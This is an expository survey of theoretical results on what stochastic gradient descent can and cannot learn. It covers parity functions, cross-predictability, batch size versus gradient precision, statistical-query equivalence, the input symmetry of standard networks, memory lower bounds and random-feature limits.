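Abbe and Sandon's Theorem 3 extends this argument from parities to any class of functions. It applies to training methods that average the gradient over $b$ fresh examples, limit each entry to a range $A$, subtract the result from the weights and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. It holds for any network and any starting weights. The theorem's upper limit on accuracy depends on two quantities, one for the class of functions and one for the training run.

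The quantity for the class is the cross-predictability, which measures how well one function drawn from the class predicts another. Draw two functions $F$ and $F'$ independently, square their correlation, and average over the draws:

$$\mathrm{CP}_\infty=\mathbb E_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb E_X\,F(X)F'(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

The functions take the values $\pm1$. If the class has only one member, the cross-predictability is 1. On a batch of $b$ examples, even unrelated functions agree or disagree somewhat by chance, which raises the value to

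$$\mathrm{CP}_b=\frac1b+\Big(1-\frac1b\Big)\mathrm{CP}_\infty .$$

With one example per step, the product $F(x)F'(x)$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, its square is always 1, and so $\mathrm{CP}_1=1$ for every class.

The quantity for the run is the junk flow, the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. Replace every label by a coin flip, and let $G_t(X,Y)$ be the change that a single example would cause at step $t$ of this run, after limiting its entries. Then

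$$\mathrm{JF}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb E\,\big\|G_t(X,Y)\big\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The junk flow does not depend on the target function. If the network has $p$ weights and $A$ includes the learning rate, the junk flow is at most $T\sqrt p\,A$. Abbe and Sandon renamed it "null-flow" in the journal version.

Theorem 3 states that the trained network errs on a new input with probability at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\mathrm{JF}}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{CP}_b^{1/4}.$$

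The proof compares training on the true labels with training on labels chosen by coin flips, from the same starting weights. A network trained on coin flips learns nothing about the target and is right half the time. At each step, the average gradients under the two sets of labels differ by some distance $d$. Because of the Gaussian noise, this difference changes the probability of any outcome by at most $d/(2\sigma)$. The sum of these changes over all steps limits how far the accuracy can rise above one half. Averaging $d$ over the functions in the class brings the cross-predictability into the bound.

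### Products of two bits and of ten

Suppose the target is the product of $k$ input bits, written as $\pm1$, and nature picks the $k$ positions at random. This is the parity problem with a subset of known size. Two different products have correlation zero, as an earlier section showed, and a product has correlation 1 with itself. The cross-predictability is therefore the probability that two draws coincide:

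$$\mathrm{CP}_\infty=\binom nk^{-1}.$$

For $n=100$ and population gradients, the values are:

| Hidden subset | Number of functions | $\mathrm{CP}_\infty$ | $\mathrm{CP}_\infty^{1/4}$ | No restriction once $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 4,950 | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| 10 positions | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | $5.8\times10^{-14}$ | $4.9\times10^{-4}$ | 1,020 |
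| Any size | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | $7.9\times10^{-31}$ | $3.0\times10^{-8}$ | $1.7\times10^{7}$ |

If $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$ is 100, for example, the theorem puts no limit on accuracy for products of two bits, but limits it to at most 55% for products of ten bits and at most 50.0003% when the subset can have any size.

However, a ratio as low as 100 requires a lot of noise. For example, a network with 10,000 weights might train for 1,000 steps and move each weight by at most 0.01 per step. Its junk flow could be as high as $1{,}000\times100\times0.01=1{,}000$, so $\sigma$ would have to be 10, a thousand times the largest step. The theorem therefore does not rule out success in any sensible training run for products of ten bits among 100. It is much more informative about parities over subsets of any size, for which Abbe and Sandon replace the power $1/4$ by $1/2$. Noise of about $10^{-10}$ is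 then enough to keep the same network's accuracy below 51%.

Smaller batches weaken the bound. With $b=1{,}000$, the term $1/b$ alone makes $\mathrm{CP}_b^{1/4}$ at least 0.18, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any class once $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$ exceeds 2.8. For products of ten bits, the batch would need on the order of $10^{13}$ examples for the bound to come close to its population value.

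If the network size, the number of steps, the range $A$ and $1/\sigma$ are all polynomial in $n$, a network can learn random products of $k$ bits from population gradients if and only if $k$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. For bounded $k$, the designer can give the first layer one unit for every possible product, so training only has to find the unit that correlates with the labels. At $n=100$, this design takes 4,950 units for $k=2$ and $1.7\times10^{13}$ for $k=10$. The number of units is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $k$, but if $k$ grows with $n$, no polynomial is large enough.

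Abbe and Sandon argue that all the conditions in the theorem are needed. Without a limit on size, a network could contain a separate section for every function in the class. Without a limit on steps, the weights could drift until they happened to match the target. A huge learning rate or derivative would amplify the weak signal in the gradient. Without noise, the designer could start some weights at a local maximum of the loss, where even a tiny push grows over time.

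But a high cross-predictability does not make a class learnable. Suppose the target function is the constant $+1$ with probability $1/\ln n$, the constant $-1$ with the same probability, and otherwise a completely random function. The cross-predictability is then about $1/\ln^2 n$, which is far from negligible, but no efficient learner can learn anything useful about most of the functions drawn. By a rough argument in the same paper, a polynomially large cross-predictability does ensure some polynomially small advantage over guessing, provided that small networks can compute the functions.

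Abbe and Sandon do not expect ordinary image or sound data to behave like parities. They give the example that whether a photograph contains a certain object correlates with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether its top left pixel is sky blue. A network can start from such a correlation and improve on it, and averaging over more examples makes the correlation easier to detect. The loss of universality therefore matters for functions where individual parts of the input reveal nothing about the label.

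### Batch size against rounding

Theorem 3 shows that universality fails for large enough batches but leaves open how large. In their 2021 paper, Abbe and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with rounding and obtain much sharper thresholds. Their update is

$$w^{(t+1)}=w^{(t)}-\gamma g_t,\qquad g_t\approx\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big[\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_{w^{(t)}}(x_{t,i}),y_{t,i}\big)\big]_1 .$$

The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]_1$ clips each entry of every example's gradient to between $-1$ and $1$. The computer then averages the clipped gradients and rounds each entry of the average to a multiple of the gradient precision $\rho$. The rounding error can be as large as $3\rho/4$, and a method counts as successful only if it works for every possible combination of these errors. A precision of $\rho=2^{-10}$ corresponds to ten binary digits after the point.

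Abbe and colleagues distinguish three ranges:

| Batch size and precision | What SGD can learn on a suitable network |
|---|---|
| $b\rho<1/8$ | Whatever any learner can learn from examples |
| In between | At least what SQ learners can learn; the upper limit is unknown |
| $b\rho^2>C\log(Tp/\delta)$ | Only what SQ learners can learn |

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $p$ the number of weights, $\delta$ the permitted increase in error and $C$ a constant. If $T$ and $p$ are polynomial in $n$, SGD is in the last range once $b$ grows faster than $\log(n)/\rho^2$. The first two results also hold for polynomial-time learners, with polynomial-size networks, but emulation then also requires $\rho<1/12$.

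The two thresholds come from two ways data can affect an average. One example can change the average of a yes-or-no quantity by $1/b$. If that is clearly more than the rounding error, the network can detect a single example. Random sampling moves the whole average by about $1/\sqrt b$. Once this is well below the rounding error, the batch average and the population average are interchangeable, and SGD gets no more information than a statistical query would provide. Between the thresholds, rounding hides individual examples but not the random fluctuation of the batch average. Abbe and colleagues did not determine whether a learner can use that fluctuation.

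For $\rho=2^{-10}$, the condition $b\rho<1/8$ guarantees emulation for batches below $1{,}024/8=128$ examples. The constants in the proof put the upper threshold at

$$b\ \ge\ \frac{128}{\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{4Tp}{\delta}.$$

With 100,000 steps, a million weights and $\delta=0.01$, the upper threshold is about 4.2 billion examples per batch. The unresolved range therefore runs from 128 to 4.2 billion, which includes most batch sizes used in practice. Higher precision widens this range, because each additional binary digit doubles the lower threshold and quadruples the upper one.

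This is still much better than Theorem 3. For the same network and number of steps, with $A=1$ and Gaussian noise of size $2^{-10}$, the general limit on the junk flow makes Theorem 3 informative only for batches larger than roughly $10^{45}$. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of error differ. An actual run may also have a junk flow much smaller than the limit.

At the other extreme, SGD with one example per step needs only $\rho<1/12$, which four binary digits provide. The same precision is enough for longer inputs and for learners that need more examples, because only the number of steps and the size of the network grow. Four digits are enough because rounding leaves a gradient entry of exactly zero at zero, so weights that SGD is supposed to leave alone do not drift. Abbe and Sandon's noise shifts every weight at every step, and their emulation needs much smaller errors.

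### What remains when SGD is only as strong as SQ learning

SGD can learn anything that SQ learning can, at any batch size, provided that $\rho$ is fine enough for the queries. If a batch is too small to answer a query accurately, the network repeats the query on more batches and averages the answers. With large batches and coarse rounding, SGD and SQ learning can therefore learn the same problems, up to polynomial factors, and neither can learn parities.

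Between queries, a statistical-query (SQ) learner can run any polynomial-time computation on the answers it has received, and SGD on a suitable network can reproduce the result. Large batches therefore rule out learning from the details of single examples, but a designer can still build a network whose final behaviour depends on an arbitrary efficient computation.

Cross-predictability and the statistical dimension, the usual measure of difficulty for SQ learners, can also give different results. The statistical dimension counts how many nearly uncorrelated functions a class contains. Abbe and Sandon's example is a class that combines the $2^n$ parities with about $2^{n^2}$ functions that agree with the first input bit on all but $n$ inputs. Because of the parities, no efficient SQ learner can learn every function in the class. But a randomly drawn function is almost never a parity, so a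 learner that outputs the first bit is nearly always right, and the cross-predictability is close to 1.

### How to extract one example from batch averages

When $b\rho<1/8$, the proof of universality uses a procedure that recovers a complete example from averages. The procedure counts how many examples in a batch have a given property. In a batch of $b$ examples, the share with that property is a multiple of $1/b$, so if an estimate of the share is off by less than $1/(2b)$, rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact count.

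The procedure builds an example one bit at a time, starting with the label. In each round, it uses a fresh batch and counts the examples that match the bits chosen so far.

1. If no example matches, it tries again with a new batch.
2. If several match, it looks at their next bit and chooses 0 or 1 with probabilities equal to the shares among the matching examples.
3. If exactly one matches, it reads all the remaining bits of that example at once.

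Take the earlier four-bit parity with hidden subset $\{1,3,4\}$ and batches of four:

| Batch (input → label) | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1100→1, 0110→1, 0011→0, 1011→1 | 3 of 4 have label 1 | Choose label 1 (probability 3/4) |
| 0001→1, 0101→1, 1010→0, 0000→0 | 2 have label 1; none of these starts with 1 | Choose 0 as the first bit |
| 1110→0, 0010→1, 1000→1, 0111→0 | 1 has label 1 and first bit 0 | Read the rest: 010 |

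In the last batch, the share of examples that match and have a 1 is 0 for the second position, 0.25 for the third and 0 for the fourth. Only one example matches, so these shares determine its bits. The procedure returns 0010 with label 1, which is a real example from the batch. It returns examples with the correct probabilities because each bit it chooses follows that bit's distribution given the earlier ones.

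All these counts must come from the same batch. Abbe and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Yang, who found that a learner allowed only one yes-or-no query per batch cannot emulate every sample-based learner, even if the answers are exact. Gradient descent avoids this restriction because it computes the gradients for all of a network's many weights from the same batch.

The network still has to turn a count into a gradient. Let $\Phi(x)$ be a list of zeros and ones that records which properties the input $x$ has. Give the network one weight for each property, start these weights at zero, and let the output be

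$$f_w(x)=1-\sum_j w_j\,\Phi_j(x).$$

The output is initially 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the loss. For the loss $\tfrac12(f_w(x)-y)^2$, the gradient for $w_j$ is minus the share of the batch that has label 0 and property $j$. A step of size 1 stores that share in $w_j$. To get the same information about examples with label 1, the network outputs 0 instead. Alternating between the two outputs doubles the number of steps, but the network never needs the label as an input. Rounding errors and the other parts of the construction reduce accuracy, so the gradient has to be four times as precise as counting alone requires, and the condition is $\rho<1/(8b)$ instead of $\rho<1/(2b)$.

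Extracting one example takes at most $10(n+1)$ rounds on average, whatever the batch size. For 100-bit parities, collecting the 120 examples that Gaussian elimination needs would take up to 242,400 steps on average after the doubling. With batches of 127, that is about 31 million examples, nearly all of which the procedure throws away. Abbe and colleagues allow $1/\delta$ times as many steps, or 24 million for $\delta=0.01$, so that the network collects enough examples in time. Averaging therefore makes the emulating network use much more data even where it does not affect what can be learned.

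### Full-batch training

If every step uses the same $m$ examples, the network can recover the whole training set. It counts the examples with a 1 in the first position, splits the examples into two groups by that bit, and keeps splitting each group by the next bit. This takes at most $m(n+1)$ counts, doesn't depend on chance, and works whenever $\rho<1/(8m)$. The network can then run any learning algorithm on the recovered examples.

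A precision of $2^{-10}$ is enough for up to 127 examples, so full-batch gradient descent on a suitable network could recover 120 examples of a 100-bit parity in about 24,000 steps, then use them to solve for the hidden subset. This is consistent with Abbe and Sandon's finding that full gradient descent fails on parities, because they use "full" to mean an average over the population or over very large fresh batches, in which no single example stands out.

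Full-batch descent needs finer precision as the training set grows, whereas the precision needed with mini-batches depends only on the batch size. But the number of binary digits grows only with the logarithm of the training set size $m$. If the designer may choose the precision to suit the problem, full-batch descent is universal for polynomial-time learning.

The limits of full-batch training at a fixed precision are much less clear. Abbe and colleagues prove that it is no stronger than SQ learning once $m\rho^2$ exceeds a constant times

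$$Tp\log\frac1\rho+\log\frac1\delta .$$

For full-batch descent, the number of examples the proof requires grows in proportion to the number of steps and weights, instead of their logarithm. This is because later steps reuse the same data as earlier ones, so the weights may come to depend on accidental features of the training set. The proof therefore has to cover every sequence of answers that the network might have received. For $\rho=2^{-10}$, a million weights and 100,000 steps, it requires about $5\times10^{20}$ examples. The paper leaves open whether full-batch descent with fixed precision can emulate every sample-based learner using a polynomial number of steps and weights.

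Practitioners usually draw mini-batches repeatedly from a fixed training set, a setting that lies between these two cases. Abbe and colleagues expect similar theorems to hold there but give no proof.

### What the model leaves out

Rounding with $\rho=2^{-10}$ differs from using a number format with ten binary digits. The model rounds to an evenly spaced grid, so any average smaller than $\rho/4$ becomes zero. Computers normally train networks with floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so the rounding error is proportional to the size of the number. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for instance, has only eight significant binary digits but can represent numbers as small as $10^{-38}$.

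This difference can matter a great deal for universality. Suppose a batch contains ten billion random inputs, which the model above would place in the SQ range for $\rho=2^{-10}$, and a gradient entry is 1 for inputs that begin with a particular 33-bit string and 0 for all others. About one input in the batch will match. If exactly one does, the average is $10^{-10}$, which the grid rounds to zero but bfloat16 stores with an error of less than half a percent. Other gradient entries could then reveal the remaining bits of that input. An emulating network might therefore read single examples from batches far larger than the theorem's threshold, as long as the computer doesn't lose that example's contribution when it sums over the batch. Floating-point numbers offer no such advantage when many examples contribute. With only eight significant bits, bfloat16 stores the averages for 5,000 and 5,001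 matches in 10,000 as the same number.

Clipping stops the designer from getting round the precision limit. Without it, the designer could multiply all of a network's gradients by a million, making a rounding error of $\rho$ insignificant. People who train with 16-bit numbers often do something similar, multiplying the loss by a large constant to keep small gradients from being rounded to zero. The networks in the proofs never produce gradients above 1, so clipping does not affect them.

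The model rounds only the averaged gradient, whereas a real computer also rounds the activations, the running sums and the weights, so a small update to a large weight may have no effect. But the model is harsher than a real computer in another respect, because it lets an adversary choose which way to round a value near the midpoint between two grid points. If the rounding were entirely predictable, a network could be designed so that an average fell right at such a midpoint, and a single example might then decide which way it was rounded. The result that large batches reduce SGD to SQ learning depends on ruling this out.

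### Why small noise is harmless and larger noise is not

Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD is universal despite some noise, and that noise can also destroy universality. These results are compatible because they concern different amounts of noise, and because the same noise disrupts a gradient averaged over many examples far more than a gradient from a single example.

SGD with one example per step can learn parities across a broad range of noise levels that prevent learning with population gradients. When the emulation trains on $t$ examples, one per step, it tolerates an error of $1/(n^2t)$ per weight and step. With population gradients, Abbe and Sandon show that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-n/20}$ is enough to prevent a polynomial-size network from learning parities, even if it trains for nearly $2^{n/10}$ steps. For $n=1{,}000$ and $t=2{,}000$, the tolerated error is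 $5\times10^{-10}$, while the noise that prevents learning is $9\times10^{-16}$. The proof for the emulation covers only much larger $n$, where the gap is even wider because the tolerated error shrinks polynomially and the noise level exponentially.

More noise defeats SGD too, even with one example per step. In another theorem, Abbe and Sandon blur both the starting weights and every update. Let $N$ be the number of weights, and let $B$ limit the first three derivatives of the loss near the weights that occur in training. They add noise to the starting weights with a standard deviation on the order of $N\gamma B/n$, and noise to each update on the order of $(N\gamma B)^{3/2}/n$. The accuracy on parities then exceeds one half by at most

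$$2q+O\!\left(\frac{TN^4B^2\gamma^2}{n}\right)+O\!\left(T\Big(\frac e4\Big)^{n/4}\right),$$

where $q$ is the probability that some derivative exceeds $B$ during training.

The middle term is small only if the learning rate $\gamma$ is small. Halving the learning rate should normally about double the number of steps a network needs, so $T$ should be proportional to $1/\gamma$. The middle term then shrinks along with $\gamma$, and the accuracy falls towards one half, provided that the derivatives stay bounded and the number of steps remains far below exponential. Even if the noise in each update is much smaller than the update itself, the starting weights are already uncertain by about the size of a step or more, which hides the small shift caused by one example. SGD can move a weight noticeably only by adding up the effects of many examples, and for parities these effects cancel.

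This theorem does not limit the emulating network, because the network takes large steps. It has at least as many weights as it has bits to store, its learning rate does not shrink as $n$ grows, and a single update moves a memory weight by a quarter or more, so the middle term is far above 1. Unlike gradual training with a low learning rate, the emulation writes each bit in one large step, so it can tolerate small noise.

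Even without added noise, SGD can fail if each step changes too few weights to record an example. Abbe and Sandon consider a version of SGD that stores each weight with on the order of $\log n$ bits and changes only a few weights per step. If the number of changed weights grows more slowly than $n/\log n$, the network cannot learn parities with better than chance accuracy in fewer than about $2^{n/24}$ steps. This holds for any polynomial memory size. An example contains $n$ bits, and each step can record only a small fraction of them before SGD moves on to the next example.

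## Does the universality hold for standard networks?

All the networks that have matched arbitrary learners so far have a program built into their wiring and starting weights. In a standard fully connected network, every input feeds every unit of the first layer, and the starting weights are random numbers unrelated to the problem. Such networks are not universal if a common cryptographic assumption holds. This is because random weights treat all input positions alike, so a network that can learn a function can also learn every version of it with the inputs rearranged.

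### Why the order of the inputs makes no difference

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, derive limits on standard networks from this symmetry. Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, so that the first layer receives the totals $Wx$, and let $P$ be a matrix that rearranges the input positions. On the rearranged example $(Px,y)$, SGD changes $W$ to $W-\gamma\,\delta\,(Px)^{\top}$, where $\delta$ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the totals. Multiplying by $P$ gives

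$$\big(W-\gamma\,\delta\,(Px)^{\top}\big)P = WP-\gamma\,\delta\,x^{\top},$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The right-hand side is the step that a network with first-layer weights $WP$ would take on the original example. Training on rearranged inputs from $W$ therefore produces the same predictions as training on the original inputs from $WP$. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, $WP$ is exactly as likely as $W$, so the network learns the rearranged problem as well as the original. For instance, one could apply the same shuffle to the pixels of every photograph in a data set, and a fully connected network would do as well as before.

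The calculation works for any matrix $P$ with $P^{\top}P = I$. If the distribution of starting weights is symmetric around zero, $P$ may also flip the signs of some inputs, and if the distribution is Gaussian, $P$ may be any rotation. Other architectures have other symmetries. For example, a transformer without position information treats all the words in its input alike.

A network that can learn the parity of bits 1, 3 and 4 can therefore learn the parity of any three bits. Abbe and Sandon had already used this argument in 2020 to extend their lower bound from random parities to a typical fixed parity. Abbe and Boix-Adserà extend it to other symmetries and to functions with real values. They measure how varied the copies of a function $f$ are by the alignment

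$$\mathcal C=\sup_h\ \mathbb E_P\Big[\big(\mathbb E_x\,f(Px)\,h(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h$ ranges over functions whose average square is 1. This is the highest average squared correlation that a single predictor can have with all the copies. For a parity over $k$ of $n$ positions it is $1/\binom nk$. Suppose the network trains for $T$ steps on population gradients with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and clipping limits the length of the network's own gradient to $R$. The chance of reducing the squared error by more than $\varepsilon$ below that of a trivial predictor is then at most

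$$\frac{\gamma R}{2\sigma}\sqrt{T\,\mathcal C}+\frac{\mathcal C}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$, $R=10$, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ and a million steps, the bound is about one in six million for the parity of 50 bits among 100. For the parity of 10 bits among 100, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information. It also gives no information for the parity of all 100 bits, because that function has only one copy.

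Any function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks with symmetric starting weights can gain a polynomially small advantage over the trivial predictor only if the function has a non-negligible weight on a parity of either a bounded number of bits or all but a bounded number. Two layers are enough in those cases, so additional depth does not help a network gain this advantage.

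The same argument limits how fast networks learn functions of a few hidden positions. A network can learn $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ by finding one position at a time, because each term adds only one new position. To learn $x_1x_2x_3+x_4$, it has to find three positions at once, which takes on the order of $n^3$ steps to do to high accuracy with a constant step size and constant noise.

These bounds need no unproved assumption, but they require noise in the gradients and an input distribution that stays the same under the rearrangements. The second condition holds for uniformly random bits but not for photographs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà leave open what happens when the data is only approximately symmetric.

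### A function that SGD cannot learn if noisy parities are hard

Gradients on single examples contain information that population gradients lose, so the limits of SGD need a different proof. Abbe and Boix-Adserà choose a very simple target, the remainder when the sum of the $\pm1$ inputs is divided by 8, and add Gaussian noise to the labels.

By symmetry, a network that can learn this target can also learn it after someone has secretly flipped the signs of the inputs in a set $S$. Let $|x|$ be the number of bits that are set in $x$, and let $p_S(x)$ be 1 if an odd number of the bits in $S$ are set and 0 otherwise. A short calculation shows that the flipped sum equals

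$$n-2|S|-2|x|+4\,p_S(x)\pmod 8 .$$

Take four bits and $S=\{1,3,4\}$, as in the earlier parity example. The inputs 1100 and 0011 each have two bits set, so the first three terms sum to $4-6-4=-6$ for both, leaving remainder 2. The first input has parity 1 and label 6, and the second has parity 0 and label 2. Anyone who can predict the flipped sum can therefore compute the parity over the unknown set $S$.

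Suppose we have noisy examples of a parity over an unknown set of $n/2$ positions. The formula converts their labels into noisy labels for the flipped sum, and a network that could learn the original target could learn from them. It would then solve the problem of learning parities from noisy labels. The best known algorithms for this problem take almost exponential time. Abbe and Boix-Adserà conclude that if the problem is hard, no fully connected network with symmetric random starting weights can bring its mean squared error on the target below 0.0001 in polynomial time. The result holds for any depth and extends to mini-batches and repeated passes over a training set.

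The target is a fair test only because random starting weights, unlike designed ones, cannot encode the answer. Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem concerns designed networks that learn an unknown function. In 2020 they distinguished this from the question of whether a randomly initialised network can learn a given function. The cryptographic result shows that the answer to that question is no for fully connected networks.

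Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, had used a similar argument with a stronger form of symmetry. His argument requires a learner that behaves the same under any invertible linear change of the inputs. Plain SGD meets this requirement only if the data are first "whitened", or transformed so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. For such learners, almost every function in a class of small ReLU networks has some input distribution on which training fails, again under a cryptographic assumption. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's result does not need whitening.

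### How much memory parities require

Small networks cannot learn parities with SGD, whatever their architecture, because of the memory bound mentioned earlier. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves this bound unconditionally, showing that a learner that sees each example once needs either at least $n^2/25$ bits of memory or exponentially many examples. The constant cannot be raised above $1/4$, because a careful version of Gaussian elimination needs only about $n^2/4$ bits. For $n=10{,}000$, the minimum is therefore between 4 million and 25 million bits.

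The proof is mainly a counting argument. Each example halves the number of subsets that are still possible, and the learner's memory has to record which ones remain. To reach one particular record in which $2^n$ candidates have been narrowed to $2^{4n/5}$, the learner must receive suitable examples on the order of $n$ times, each with exponentially small probability. The probability of reaching that record is therefore $2^{-\Omega(n^2)}$. There must be $2^{\Omega(n^2)}$ such records before the learner is likely to reach one of them, and distinguishing that many takes on the order of $n^2$ bits.

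For networks with weights of ordinary precision, this is the limit of about $n^2/\log n$ edges given earlier. Abbe and Sandon's construction comes close to that limit, since it learns parities with a network of size $n^2$ and on the order of $\log n$ layers. The network needs this many layers because it has to combine $n$ bits using two-input gates. Gates with more inputs would reduce the depth.

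For standard networks, however, this memory limit hardly matters, so it would not explain a failure to learn parities. A fully connected layer of $m$ units with $n$ inputs has $mn$ weights. At 32 bits each, they take up more than $n^2/25$ bits once $m$ is larger than $n/800$. With 10,000 inputs, 13 units are enough.

The known limits are also weaker for learners that see their examples more than once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a result by Garg, Raz and Tal that a learner making two passes over the data, with memory that grows more slowly than $n^{1.5}$ bits, needs at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ examples.

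### Sparse parities: the 2022 experiments

Standard networks do learn parities of a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 configurations, including two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, and tried each with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. In every combination, for at least one of four learning rates, at least five of 25 runs labelled all 8,192 test inputs correctly within 100,000 steps. A small transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

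The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, which is close to the minimum for statistical query learners. In most configurations the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. SGD was probably not searching at random for the right subset, although that could also explain this pattern. A random search sometimes succeeds early, and Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples SGD drew.

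They explain the plateau by slow progress in the weights that does not yet affect the error. Consider a single ReLU unit with five inputs whose weights all start at 1, trained on the parity of bits 1 and 2. For simplicity, let the loss be minus the output times the label. The population gradient for each weight is then minus a correlation between a parity and the majority vote of the five inputs:

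| Weight | Correlation that determines its gradient | Change after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 and 2 | Majority with one bit | $+0.1875$ |
| Bits 3, 4 and 5 | Majority with the product of three bits | $-0.0625$ |

The relevant weights grow and the others shrink, even though a single unit cannot compute the parity and its error barely changes. Barak and colleagues tracked weight changes like these during training and found steady progress throughout the plateau in the error.

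The difference between the two kinds of weight shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples, or about $10^{18}$ for 10 bits among 100. The proof for ReLU networks assumes starting weights of $\pm1$ and batches of about $n^k$ examples, so it does not explain why training also worked with a batch size of 1. The experiments were also small, and on larger inputs the number of steps grew faster than the original power law.

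### Dense parities and the parity of all bits

When both $k$ and $n-k$ grow with $n$, a parity of $k$ of the $n$ bits has too many rearranged copies for gradient descent with noisy population gradients to learn it. Networks with Gaussian starting weights had also repeatedly failed to learn the parity of all $n$ bits in experiments. That failure was harder to explain, because this parity has only one copy and a statistical query learner could output it without making any queries.

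Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove this failure for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and the unit's on-off state, which is a weighted majority vote of the inputs. With equal weights and 101 inputs, the correlation for the full parity is about 0.04 in magnitude. With Gaussian weights, its root mean square is at most $8\times10^{-6}$, and this bound falls exponentially as the parity covers more inputs. The noise in the updates then hides the signal, so the weights move at random.

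For a network with 1,000 hidden units, 2,000 input bits and noise of 0.01, their theorem implies that after 100,000 steps the loss is still almost certainly within $10^{-48}$ of its trivial value. But the constants are large, so for this network the theorem applies only if the subset contains at least 1,326 positions, whereas in experiments training already fails with a few dozen. The theorem also assumes that the noise added at every step has the same standard deviation as the starting weights, which is far more than anyone would use in practice.

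Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove a similar result that allows much smaller noise, and show that it depends on the starting weights:

| Starting weights of the hidden layer | Parity of all $n$ bits |
|---|---|
| $+1$ or $-1$ at random | Learned in polynomial time |
| The same, plus Gaussian noise up to order $1/n$ | Learned in polynomial time |
| The same, plus noise between order $1/n$ and a certain constant | Unknown |
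| The same, plus noise above that constant | No better than guessing |
| Gaussian | No better than guessing |

Weights of $\pm1$ work because each hidden unit's total happens to determine the parity of the input. If an input $x$ differs from the unit's weights $w$ in $m$ positions, the total is $n-2m$, and the product of the inputs is $(-1)^m$ times the product of the weights. With on the order of $n^4$ hidden ReLU units, a single step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough to learn the function. With Gaussian weights, each position influences the total differently, so the total no longer determines $m$.

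In experiments with 50 bits, a four-layer network learned the full parity when it started with weights of $\pm1$, but its accuracy fell as noise in these weights increased. It still learned to some extent at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, but not with longer inputs. Setting a fifth of the initial weights to zero, or drawing them from $\pm1$ and $\pm2$, also prevented learning. The success therefore depends on one particular choice of initial weights.

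The full parity also shows that standard networks, unlike designed ones, can be weaker than statistical query learning. A two-layer network initialized with Gaussian weights fails to learn this function, which a statistical query learner can output without making any queries.

Both impossibility proofs use population gradients and a loss equal to minus the output times the label. With this loss, the gradient does not depend on how well the network predicts, which makes the random movement of the weights much easier to analyze. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove failure only for a single ReLU unit.

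### Learning under every input distribution

Parities over uniform inputs are an extreme case. A broader way to measure the power of standard training is to compare it with a simpler method, in which the learner draws random functions, called random features, before seeing any data and then adjusts only the weights of their sum.

Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, prove a limit on gradient descent's advantage over random features when training has to succeed under every input distribution. Suppose mini-batch gradient descent learns every function in a class to a squared loss of at most $1/10$, whatever the input distribution. Suppose also that the batches are large enough, relative to the gradient precision $\rho$, to reduce this training to statistical query learning. Then, for any distribution over the class,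 a sum of random features can, with high probability, approximate a target drawn from it. The number of features is polynomial in $Tp/\rho^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $p$ the number of weights.

The proof starts with a curious way to predict the label $f(z)$ of a new input. Draw another function $g$ from the class, take one labelled example $(x,f(x))$, and predict $g(z)\,g(x)\,f(x)$. This is correct if $g$ agrees with $f$ on both inputs or on neither. Averaged over $f$ and $g$, the accuracy is

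$$\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{CP}_\infty ,$$

where $\mathrm{CP}_\infty$ is the cross-predictability from the previous section. If SGD can learn the class under every distribution, this advantage is at least polynomially large. A standard technique called boosting then combines many such weak predictors, each of which is a random member of the class up to a sign, into an accurate one.

The polynomial is too large for anyone to use the theorem to replace a real network. For 100,000 steps, a million weights and $\rho=2^{-10}$, the proof allows more than $10^{400}$ features. The theorem also fails when the precision is fine enough for SGD to read single examples, because a designed network can then learn parities under every distribution, and a polynomial number of random features cannot represent most parities. Gradient descent may do much more than random features on a particular distribution,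 and Karchmer and Malach interpret their result as a reason to make assumptions about the data.

Their theorem allows exceptions for a small share of the targets. A stricter comparison requires one fixed list of features such that each function in the class has a weighted sum of them with the correct sign on every input. The length of the shortest such list is the class's dimension complexity. In 2026 Vitaly Feldman, Pritish Kamath and Nathan Srebro asked whether the dimension complexity must be small for every class that natural gradient training learns under all distributions. *VALG* (2026), a paper about an AI system for research on machine learning theory, gives a precise version of the question, which is whether the dimension complexity is at most a constant times the number of steps times the number of weights for SGD on fully connected ReLU networks.

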